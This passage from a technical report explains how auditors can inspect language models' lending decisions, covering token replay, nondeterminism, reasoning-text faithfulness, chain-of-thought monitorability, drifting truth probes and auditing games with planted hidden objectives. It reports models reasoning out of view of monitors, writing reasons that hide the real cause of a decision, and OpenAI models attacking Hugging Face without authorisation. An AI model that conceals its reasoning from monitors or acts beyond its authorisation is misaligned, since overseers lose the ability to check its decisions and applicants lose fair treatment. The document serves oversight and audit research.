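| A limited number of neurons to patch so that other inputs give a chosen input's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A circuit of any size, and one neuron whose removal breaks it | Efficient method exists | Open question |

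An NP-hard problem has no method that is efficient in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. NP-complete problems are NP-hard, but their proposed solutions are easy to check. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder still. The searches in the first three rows remain hard even when the number of layers is limited, or when a circuit close to the smallest is acceptable.

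These worst-case results mean that no method can be efficient on every possible network, but trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible, though they think the evidence so far points the other way. They also show that the NP-complete problems can be converted into satisfiability problems, which existing programs often solve reasonably well. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) continues the search for automated methods with provable guarantees.

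An auditor may also be able to settle for a weaker result, which Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit (last row of the table). To find one, the auditor can put the neurons in any order and remove them starting from the first. The full network gives the original output, and we can assume that an empty one does not, so the output must change at some point. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 19 runs for the 458,752 neurons of Llama 3 8B. The resulting circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons, but at least one neuron is known to be essential to it.

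A circuit that reproduces a refusal for one loan file, or even for a large sample of files, may fail on the next application. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this gap between working on some inputs and working on all of them partly explains why some circuits look faithful in tests and then fail on other data.

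## What the model carries forward while it generates text

An attribution graph or a patching experiment explains one output token. A refusal with written reasons may contain hundreds of tokens, and the model runs again for each one. To explain the whole text, an auditor also needs to know what passes from one run to the next.

### The generation loop

After each run of the model, the program uses a rule to pick one token and adds it to the sequence. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of the text. Suppose a loan file takes up 1,000 tokens and the reply begins "Denied: high debt", with one token for each word and one for the colon.

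| Run | Positions the model computes | Positions it reads from storage | Token added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,000 | None | Denied |
| 2 | 1,001 | 1 to 1,000 | : |
| 3 | 1,002 | 1 to 1,001 | high |
| 4 | 1,003 | 1 to 1,002 | debt |

The model's weights stay the same while it generates text. The vectors at earlier positions also stay the same, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting them. Each run after the first adds only one token and the vectors at one new position. People who say that a model's internal state changes during a conversation are describing this growth.

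### How much the model stores

The stored part is the KV cache, which holds the keys and values that later positions need for attention. Llama 3 8B has 32 attention heads in each layer, but groups of four share the same keys and values, so each layer stores only eight keys and eight values per token. Each has 128 entries, and an entry usually takes two bytes. Across 32 layers, one token therefore needs

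32 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes.

The cache does not contain the residual stream, which most interpretability methods use. To record it after every layer, an auditor would have to save 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers per token (the match with the byte count above is a coincidence). The table shows the totals for a text of 10,000 tokens.

| What someone could save | Numbers per token | Size for 10,000 tokens |
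|---|---|---|
| Token numbers, at four bytes each | 1 | 40 kilobytes |
| KV cache | 65,536 | 1.3 gigabytes |
| Residual stream after every layer | 131,072 (1.3 billion in total) | 2.6 gigabytes |

The list of tokens is about 33,000 times smaller than the cache. An auditor who has the weights can rebuild both of the other rows from that list.

### Tokens as the only state that must persist

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, make this the basis of a general account of what models write before an answer. They treat the model as a function M that takes a sequence S and returns one token:

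Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ),

where ⊕ means "add to the end". If the random seed counts as part of the function, nothing else has to survive from one run to the next. The cache saves time, but it contains nothing that the model could not recompute from the tokens.

Levy and colleagues compare a model generating text to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The words have to be enough to continue the work, but they need not record everything the person thought, and an outsider might misread them.

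For the same reason, Levy and colleagues distinguish reasoning tokens, which the model uses as input to later runs, from reasoning text, which is what a person gets by reading those tokens as ordinary language. They use the Catalan numbers, a sequence that occurs in many counting problems, to show how the two can differ. The first number is C₀ = 1, and each later one follows from the earlier ones:

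Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀.

A program that appends one number to a list on each run produces 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. On the last run it computes 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42. The program needs the earlier numbers, but few people would say that "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" explains how it got 42.

The written steps are incomplete. They contain results without the calculations between them, and different calculations can give the same results. A program could also get 42 by multiplying 14 by 3, since the ratio between neighbouring Catalan numbers follows a simple formula. That program would use only the last number on the list, and a reader who saw only the output could not tell which of the two programs had produced it. Levy and colleagues also imagine a program that computes two numbers in each run and writes down only the second, so it would produce 1, 5, 42 and leave out half of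 the steps.

A program may also use symbols differently from how a reader would interpret them. For example, it could add 10 to every number before writing it and subtract 10 after reading it. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would still correctly report 42 at the end.

These examples show what language models can do, not what they usually do. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training on huge amounts of ordinary text may make models more likely to use words in their ordinary sense. A model writing in a loan file may use "the debt ratio is above the limit" in that sense, but an auditor cannot assume so from the wording alone.

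### Why models write intermediate results down

Written tokens also let a model do calculations that are too long for a single forward pass. A model's depth limits how far it can get in one pass (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

When attention reads the cache at a new position, layer 21 can use what layer 20 added at earlier positions, but layer 5 cannot. Information moves to later positions and higher layers, never to lower layers. In Llama 3 8B, a chain of steps, each depending on the last, can therefore pass through at most 32 layers, even if the text is thousands of tokens long. Writing a result as a token removes this limit, because the next run feeds the token's starting vector into the first layer.

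Choosing one of 128,256 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits of information, while a residual-stream vector at two bytes per entry takes up 65,536 bits. Most of what the model computed therefore cannot appear in the token it writes.

As a rough guide, reasoning text is likely to be informative when the model needs to write down intermediate results. For example, it may need to write down subtotals if it has to add up twenty debts, convert them to monthly payments and divide by income. If it is given a debt-to-income ratio of 48%, as in the mortgage experiment of Agarwal and colleagues, it can probably reach a decision without writing anything.

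### Replaying a decision

Although the vectors depend on the entire preceding text, an auditor can in principle reconstruct the state behind a particular decision by a standard transformer. With the weights and a full log of the tokens, the auditor can run the whole sequence through the model in one pass. The causal mask ensures that each position receives only what it received originally, so the pass rebuilds the vectors at every position, including those from which the model chose "Denied".

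This replay involves no sampling, since the log already contains the tokens that the rule picked. It also checks the log. If the model assigns almost zero probability to many of the recorded tokens, the log is probably incomplete or comes from a different model.

Replay lets the auditor apply probes, patching and the other methods to the original case rather than to an imitation of it. It does not give the reasons for the decision, and for 10,000 tokens it yields 1.3 billion unlabeled residual-stream numbers.

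Several practical problems can prevent an exact replay. The simplest is that the log contains only the prompt and the decision, without the reasoning tokens in between, so the auditor has to generate those tokens again. If the model originally sampled them at random, the new text will usually differ unless the auditor has the random seed and the same software.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

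Always picking the most probable token ("temperature 0") should remove the randomness, but many commercial services still give varying answers at this setting. The reason begins with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary of work by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example

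(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

These small differences can change a decision. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and the score for "deny" is the sum of 1.00 and four contributions of 0.004. If the computer adds the contributions to 1.00 one at a time, each sum of 1.004 rounds back to 1.00. If it adds the contributions together first, it gets 1.00 + 0.016, which rounds to 1.02. If the score for "approve" is 1.01, the first order leads to approval and the second to denial. Real models keep more digits, so a change like this requires two nearly equal scores, but once one token differs, every later run starts from a different text.

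In passages quoted by Willison (2025), Thinking Machines says results vary because demand on the server varies. In September 2025, the company rejected a common explanation that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums. An applicant's result could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment.

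In Thinking Machines' experiment, 1,000 runs of the same prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different outputs. When the company replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical. Morph (2026), in an article also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports both results and estimates the overhead of full determinism at about 34%. Morph sells code-editing models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The experiment used only one prompt, and the number of different outputs would vary with the model and the length of the text.

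Batching is much less of a problem for an auditor who has the full token log. Replay forces the model to follow the recorded text, so rounding differences from batching shift the vectors slightly but cannot change the text. These differences matter most when "approve" and "deny" had nearly the same score. The replay might then favour the opposite decision, which would show that the original result depended on rounding.

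### What a log has to contain

A transcript of the visible conversation is rarely a full token log, because it may lack the provider's standing instructions, documents that the program retrieved, and the reasoning tokens. A full log should also record token numbers rather than plain text, because the same characters can form different sequences of tokens, and a model does not always split a word as its tokeniser would. Tang and colleagues found that changing only the split can turn a wrong answer into a correct one.

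When a long conversation approaches the maximum length, many programs replace the older part with a summary. The model then works from the summary, so the auditor needs its exact wording to replay later decisions, and needs the original to see what was left out. If the summary omitted that an applicant's income included a one-off bonus, the replay would be accurate, but it could not show that the lender once had that information.

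Some services also save memory by rounding the cached vectors further or deleting part of the cache. An auditor then can't reconstruct the cache from the tokens and weights alone, and has to repeat the same rounding or deletion.

### Planning a rhyme before writing the line

An auditor can recompute the model's vectors from a full log, but a person reading the log may still miss what those vectors contain. In the best-known example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

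In the attribution graph, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Those features then raised the score of "rabbit" at the end of that line. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature taken from another poem. They tried this at each position in turn, and only the change at the line break affected the last word. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it.

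Researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned ahead, or the dictionary of features may have lacked features for the planned words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in their 2026 natural language autoencoder study. They edited a description of the activation at the line break, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and "habit" with "house", and this changed the rhyme about half of the time. When the edit was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, with about equal frequency.

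Some of the lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer, may extend over several tokens, or may have been partly lost when the second model rebuilt the vector. The experiment therefore confirms that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme, but doesn't show that it contains the whole plan.

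Planning is weaker in smaller open models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In a simple task, models that planned had a feature for an upcoming word such as "accountant", and this feature made them write "an" rather than "a" before it. The ability to plan grew with model size. When writing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead.

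These results fit with tokens being the only state that has to persist. The model carries the plan to the end of the line through the cached keys and values at the line break, which it would compute again from the same text. But the token at that position is a line break, so a reader can't tell from the text that "rabbit" is coming. A lending model could similarly settle on a refusal before it writes the first reason, and the reasons might then follow from the refusal. We don't know whether lending models do this, but patching experiments could test it.

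### Where to look in a long answer

A single token position can carry a plan, but information about a text's subject seems to be spread across many positions. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave 1,024 picture captions to Qwen3-14B and asked it to imagine each scene. The model wrote 128 tokens per caption without seeing the pictures. They then checked whether captions of similar pictures led to similar vectors, using a separate vision model to measure how similar the pictures were.

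The average of the vectors at all generated positions matched the pictures better than the vector at any single position. Combining the averages over the beginning, middle and end of the answer also worked better than using any one of them alone. The same pattern appeared with maths problems, science questions and descriptions of proteins.

Averaging the vectors of the prompt brought no such gain. The score was 0.184 for the prompt and 0.410 for the generated tokens, even though the prompt already contained the caption. Writing about the scene apparently makes the information easier to recover. An auditor who reads only the last vector of a loan prompt might therefore miss information that is clearer in the vectors of the model's full answer. But the score measures how well the vectors group similar examples, not which information affects a decision.

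### What reasoning text leaves out

Levy and colleagues review evidence that reasoning text does not reliably list the causes of a decision, so an auditor can't rely on it to avoid most of this work. In some of the studies, the text omitted factors that had demonstrably influenced the answer. Similarly, in the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, the model's reasoning rarely cited religion in cases where a change of religion flipped the decision.

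The other studies examine how the text a model writes relates to its computation. Models sometimes ignore details in text they have just written. Researchers have also trained models to produce irrelevant reasoning text and still give accurate answers. In one experiment, human readers could not identify which parts of a reasoning text had caused later parts.

The evidence supports the claim that reasoning text is not reliably faithful, which is narrower than Levy and colleagues' conclusion that it is not a faithful explanation. A model that writes down a subtotal and then uses it has described that step correctly. An auditor can test this by changing the subtotal in the log and letting the model continue. If the final figure changes accordingly, the model used the subtotal, but if it doesn't change, the model may have worked out the figure in some other way.

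### Solving more without writing it down

Newer models can do more of their reasoning before they write anything. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that relevant aspects of the model's behaviour are harder to identify from the text.

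OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for the causes of this trend. "Chain of thought" is the usual name for reasoning text. The researchers measured how well models solve problems without it, and also how well models can control what it contains. The main influence on the first measure was perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text before any further training. If pₜ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at position t, the perplexity over N tokens is

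exp(−(1/N) Σₜ log pₜ).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better, and it was associated with better unwritten reasoning. Some changes in architecture also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the reasoning text.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence of the link with perplexity and asks all the leading developers to publish their own figures. If the link holds, reasoning text will become less complete as a side effect of ordinary progress, because lower perplexity is what developers aim for in the first stage of training.

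The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion by testing leading models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI's summary of that work, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), adds that oversight matters more because developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended.

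Given this evidence, an auditor can no longer argue that a model must have written down an important consideration in order to use it. That argument was already weak for decisions as simple as comparing a few ratios. The evidence does not prove that a particular model leaves out the reasons for a particular decision. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies, since a model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps may still write them out.

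### Why auditors should still read it

Reasoning text often contains information missing from the final answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading it can be far more effective for detecting misbehaviour than watching only a model's actions and outputs. The underlying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes several types of test to measure this. One type changes something in the model's situation and checks whether the reasoning text reveals the effect. For example, a lender could change the census tract in an application and, if the decision changes, check whether the text mentions the neighbourhood.

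Reasoning text has also helped investigators after the fact. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, quoted in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026), said that reading the models' reasoning text was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened. This suggests that reasoning text could help auditors of lending decisions too. If an applicant's neighbourhood appears in it as a concern, the auditor has a strong lead, but the lack of any mention is much weaker evidence that the neighbourhood played no part.

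*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several leading developers and institutes, similarly describes monitoring reasoning text as imperfect but promising, and recommends it alongside other safety methods. It also warns that the opportunity to monitor this text might be fragile, and the results from late 2026 support that warning.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) added a training stage that rewards mutual information between a model's reasoning text and its output, which is the amount by which knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the output. This improved all three models they tested whose reasoning text had become less monitorable, each in a different way. In models without such damage, the text became a better basis for predicting unsafe responses.

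Training with this reward can make the text agree more closely with a loan decision without making it state what caused the decision. For example, "the debt ratio is too high, so I will deny" allows a perfect prediction of the outcome, even if the real cause was the neighbourhood.

### Models that reason in vectors

Developers can also let a model do more computation between tokens. Kahn reports that OpenAI used recurrent depth, or looped transformers, in part of GPT-6 Astra. A looped model puts its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. If Llama 3 8B ran all its layers four times, a chain of unwritten steps could pass through 128 layers instead of 32.

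Wildeford called this "potentially reckless" and said that moving away from readable reasoning text would be the wrong direction. Several safety experts were alarmed mainly because other developers might copy and extend the technique. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company wanted to keep reasoning text monitorable, and OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the text legible. Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, which agrees with the later finding about perplexity.

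Looping makes reasoning text less complete, but an auditor can still replay the model's computation because the tokens still determine every vector. In a more radical design, the model feeds a vector directly into its next run instead of choosing a token. An auditor could still start again from the prompt, but without written tokens to fix the input to each run, small rounding differences could build up from one run to the next. The auditor would need either exactly reproducible software or a record of the vectors.

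## How the same internal direction changes meaning during a conversation

A full token log lets an auditor rebuild the vectors at every position. To read them with a probe, the auditor must also assume that a direction means the same thing late in a conversation as at the start. Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this assumption in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) and found it can fail within a few turns.

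The vectors for earlier tokens never change, but if the model processes the same question and answer on turn 1 and again on turn 10, the second set of vectors also depends on everything in between. The vectors for a correct answer can then be on the side of a direction where the vectors for wrong answers used to be.

### A direction for factuality

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B. The researchers prepared yes/no questions for which "yes" was correct as often as "no". Some were generic questions about basic science or the model's identity, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

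Lampinen and colleagues appended "Yes" and then "No" to each question and recorded the residual stream at that word, so they could compare a correct answer with a wrong one whichever answer the model would have given. They then trained a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to separate correct from wrong answers.

If φ(q, a) is the classifier's score for answer a to question q before conversion to a probability, a⁺ is the correct answer and a⁻ the wrong one, the margin for a set of questions is

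margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)].

Suppose the two questions are "Is a debt ratio of 48% above a limit of 40%?" and "Does a missed payment improve a credit record?", with these invented scores.

| Point in the conversation | First question: correct, wrong | Second question: correct, wrong | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, −1 | 1, −1 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Later | −2, 1 | 1, 0 | −3 + 1 = −2 |

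At the later point, the wrong answer to the first question is on the factual side. The answers to the second question are still in the right order, so a negative margin does not mean that every answer has flipped. The margin also does not change when all scores shift equally. Subtracting 3 from every score at the start would leave the margin at 5, but the classifier would then label all four answers false.

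### The opposite-day test

In the first test, which lasted three turns, the user said it was opposite day and asked for opposite answers. The model then gave scripted wrong answers to two questions, saying in one that the Earth is about a million times the size of the sun. After the first turn, the gap between correct and wrong answers to new science questions had shrunk substantially along the factuality direction. By the end, the wrong answers were on the factual side. A direction for ethics flipped in the same way, and Qwen3 14B showed similar but noisier changes.

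The direction may have tracked which answer the prompt called for, since ordinary prompts call for the correct one. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues trained a second direction on the generic questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, labelling the answers by their actual truth in both cases. They used this more robust direction in the main experiments.

### Conversations that flip the probe

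The researchers replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One was a published exchange about whether a model is conscious. In the other, a model began by describing the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in some Indian religious traditions) and ended by calling itself a god.

In both cases, the margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions on the conversation's topic. Training the direction to work during opposite day had not made it robust to these conversations.

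Several variations help to narrow down the cause:

- Gemma took part in the consciousness conversation itself, with nearly the same user messages. The topic answers flipped much as they had in the replay.
- Two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The representations moved back and forth as Gemma took each side.
- The user asked for a science-fiction story, and the model supplied one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect, and a story about a conscious language model had somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations.
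- Smaller models read the same conversations. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma, and the 4-billion-weight version changed little, perhaps because it makes less use of context.

Choosing another layer would not have avoided the problem. Factuality became readable about a third of the way through the model, and the flip was present from there onwards.

When the researchers added a turn in which the model switched roles and criticised its own claims about chakras, the topic margin moved partway back towards the correct answers. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly got worse, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

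### What the model answered

Lampinen and colleagues also measured how often Gemma's own answers were correct.

| Questions | No earlier conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not reported |
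| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | Not reported | 0% |

These figures measure which answer the model gives, whereas the probe scores both answers, whichever one the model chooses. The two measures can disagree, as they did in the turn of self-criticism. They changed together after the chakra conversation, when the model gave only wrong answers about chakras and the probe placed those answers on the factual side. Accuracy on identity questions also fell, from 90.0% to 63.3%, which suggests that a conversation can affect questions that seem unrelated to its topic.

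### Steering in the wrong direction

To test interventions, the researchers found another direction that should make "yes" more likely when added at the token just before the answer. With no earlier conversation, adding it made "yes" more likely for questions about chakras, but after the chakra conversation it made "no" more likely. The effect on questions about consciousness was similar in both contexts, but the chakra result shows that an intervention that passes a test in one long conversation can fail in another.

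A developer might steer a model along a "creditworthy" direction and find that this reduces refusals on short applications. The same steering could increase refusals after a long exchange with an applicant. The experiment does not show that the flipped factuality representations caused Gemma's wrong answers, because it used a different direction at a different position.

### Changed belief, role-play or a faulty probe

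Lampinen and colleagues lean towards the interpretation that the representations follow the role the model is playing, rather than that the conversation changed what the model treats as true. The argument between two copies supports this, since a settled belief would not reverse with every message. The weak effect of labelled fiction also supports it, since the model can write about a character without having to speak as one.

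However, playing a role does not always change a truth probe's scores this much. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical personas, including Darwin. They used a probe to score claims that the persona would have believed but are now known to be false, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training on in-character answers raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. When the model asserted such a claim and the user objected, it defended the claim 14.2% of the time.

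Models with emergent misalignment, a broad change in behaviour after training on narrow harmful examples, gave very different results. Their falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the same scale, and they defended false claims 56% of the time when challenged. Challenging a claim therefore helps check how deep a change goes, although a model might also defend a claim just to stay in character.

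It is unclear why Gemma's representations flipped when those of the historical personas barely moved. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly placed statements in the user's message, but putting them in the model's own turn did not significantly change the results. The length and content of the conversations may matter more, and the models and probes also differed.

A third possibility is that the probe never measured factuality. von Klinski and colleagues found that some lie detectors partly track how likely an answer is. In one test, they showed Llama examples in which a scoring rule rewarded wrong answers, so that a wrong answer became more likely than the correct one on the next question. One earlier probe scored 0.399, below the chance level of 0.5. Wrong answers were also more likely at the end of the chakra conversation, so a probe that tracked likelihood would flip there too. Training on opposite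 day should have made the probe rely less on likelihood, but it covered only one kind of prompt.

Von Klinski and colleagues built a probe to separate truth from compliance, and it did better. On Gemma 3 27B, the model that Lampinen and colleagues used, it scored at least 0.9 even when correct and wrong answers followed the same role prompt. This suggests that a probe can still tell correct answers from wrong ones while the model plays a role. But these were single exchanges, and nobody has reported how the probe performs on the chakra conversation.

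A truth probe should respond to relevant context, because whether "the applicant has repaid the loan" is true depends on the applicant's file. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that truth probes generally do this, but that they also respond to irrelevant context. It found evidence that the directions these probes identify help determine how the model represents later statements that follow from earlier ones.

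The Gemma experiments cannot settle which interpretation is right. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few concepts, and they used only a few conversations because each one needs its own questions. They read the vectors after the answer, which makes it hard to test whether the vectors influence it, and asking the question may change the model's role. The mechanism behind the flips is unknown.

### New relations between familiar words

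Representations can also reorganise without role-play or any dispute about facts. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed familiar words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of the words visited by moving repeatedly between neighbouring squares. The list never described the grid, but when it was long enough, the average vectors for the words formed a recognisable grid in a late layer.

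To measure the change, the researchers used Dirichlet energy:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ |hᵢ − hⱼ|².

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. If one neighbour stays at (0, 0) and the other moves from (3, 4) to (0, 1), their squared distance falls from 25 to 1. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting valid next words.

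Familiar meanings sometimes persisted. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a new order, the usual weekly circle remained in the two directions with the most variation, and the new order appeared in the next two. With enough examples, the model predicted the new order well. An auditor who plotted only the first two directions would have missed the structure that matched the model's predictions.

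The new structure may also be of limited use to the model. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) studied the same kind of task and found that models often cannot apply such representations flexibly.

### Shifts in opinion and persona

Longer contexts can also change the opinions a model expresses. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned models before and after the models debated a topic, faced persuasion, read long texts or did research. GPT-5's stated position changed in 54.7% of cases after debates on moral dilemmas and safety questions. Grok 4's changed in 27.2% of cases after it read political texts. The models' choices in tasks that implied a position, such as choosing a tool, also changed, though not always by the same amount.

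In a small test with conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases, and still did so after the researchers masked the 200 sentences closest to each topic. The shifts therefore did not depend only on the most relevant passages, and an auditor might not be able to trace a changed opinion to a particular sentence in a loan file. But Geng and colleagues measured only answers and actions, so their results do not show whether any internal direction changed meaning.

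Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, subtracted the average activation of a model playing other characters from its average activation as an ordinary assistant. The resulting direction measures how assistant-like the model is. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, three models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

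The content of the latest user message best predicted where the model's next response fell along the axis. It explained 53% to 77% of the variation in that position, but only about 10% of the variation in how much it changed from the previous response. One unusual message could therefore affect the position more than a gradual build-up, although each message also depends on the earlier conversation.

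Lu and colleagues treat their direction as having a fixed meaning while the model moves along it, whereas in the Gemma experiments the factuality direction's relation to the truth reversed. Discussions of AI consciousness produced both changes, so the two may be connected, but neither study tested this.

Lu and colleagues also tried to keep models near the assistant end by activation capping. If v is the assistant direction, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest allowed value, the new activation is

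h_new = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

With v = (1, 0), τ = 2 and h = (0.5, 3), the dot product is 0.5, which is 1.5 below the limit τ, so the activation becomes (2, 3). An activation already above the limit stays the same. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful persona, without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. The evidence from long conversations consists of case studies, and it is unknown whether capping would also stop a factuality probe from flipping.

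### Dictionaries that ignore earlier text

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a related weakness because they process each token's activation separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that the standard training objective implicitly treats the features at each position as independent of those at every other position. If z₁ to z_T are the lists of feature strengths at T positions, this means

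P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × … × P(z_T).

The objective also assumes that the typical number of active features stays the same throughout a text. But in the two models that Lubana and colleagues examined, the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew with position. The previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in an activation.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that allows too few active features can assign different sets of features to almost identical activations. An auditor might see a "debt" feature switch off between two tokens of a loan file and conclude that the model had stopped representing debt, even though the activation had barely changed.

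Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a part that the earlier text predicts and a part that is new:

xₜ = x_predictable,t + x_new,t.

Only the new part has to be sparse and independent over time. On Gemma-2-2B, the method explained 73% of the variance in activations from simple stories, about the same as the best SAE. The predictable part followed the events in a story and separated the user's messages from the assistant's, which SAEs did poorly. In a version of Park and colleagues' grid task, replacing the predictable part changed the next-word predictions as intended for four of nine words, compared with none for any of the SAEs.

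The method still assumes that the new parts are independent, and it worked less well in a late layer of Llama. Lubana and colleagues did not test whether it would reveal a change in factuality. Lampinen and colleagues tested probes rather than SAEs, so their warning that dictionary entries may also change meaning is an inference.

### Validating a probe on long conversations

A probe's accuracy on short prompts is weak evidence that it works late in a conversation. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) studies probes that detect whether a request contains enough information to answer. In 74% to 98% of conversations, a probe trained on single messages indicated one to two turns too early that the model had enough information. A lender using such a probe could let the model decide on a loan before the applicant had supplied a missing income figure.

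Training probes on conversations may help. Probes trained on individual conversation turns scored 0.925 to 0.935 on other conversations, but a simple classifier that used only details such as the turn number and context length scored higher. A probe can therefore score well on long texts because of how the researchers constructed the texts, so an auditor should compare it with such simple classifiers.

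An auditor could stop a loan conversation at several points and add questions that the loan file clearly answers, such as whether the applicant reported a late payment. Recording both possible answers to each question would show whether the margin between them changes as the conversation grows. General-knowledge questions would not be enough, because in the Gemma experiments their answers stayed stable while answers about the conversation's topic flipped.

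Researchers have begun to build suitable tests. *Telling FIBS* includes 1,764 long examples for testing lie detectors, ranging from 5,493 to 190,011 tokens. In some, the model answers a question, analyses a long passage and then has to say whether its first answer was a lie. These examples test whether a probe still works after a long interruption, but not whether it still works after a gradual change of role.

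Tests of this length take a lot of memory and computation. Saving one layer of Llama 3 8B's activations for a text of 54,354 tokens, the median length in that set, takes about 445 megabytes at two bytes per entry. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that its long-context training data did not fit in the memory of the processors used for training, so the developers had to load it in parts. They also had to spread the long-context tests over many machines.

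## What audits with access to a model's internals have found

An auditor of a real model does not know in advance which fault to look for, or whether there is one. Researchers imitate this with auditing games, in which one group plants a fault in a model and people or AI agents try to find it without being told what it is. Because the first group knows what the fault is, it can count how often the auditors succeed.

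### A model with a planted motive

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with a model that had a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective.

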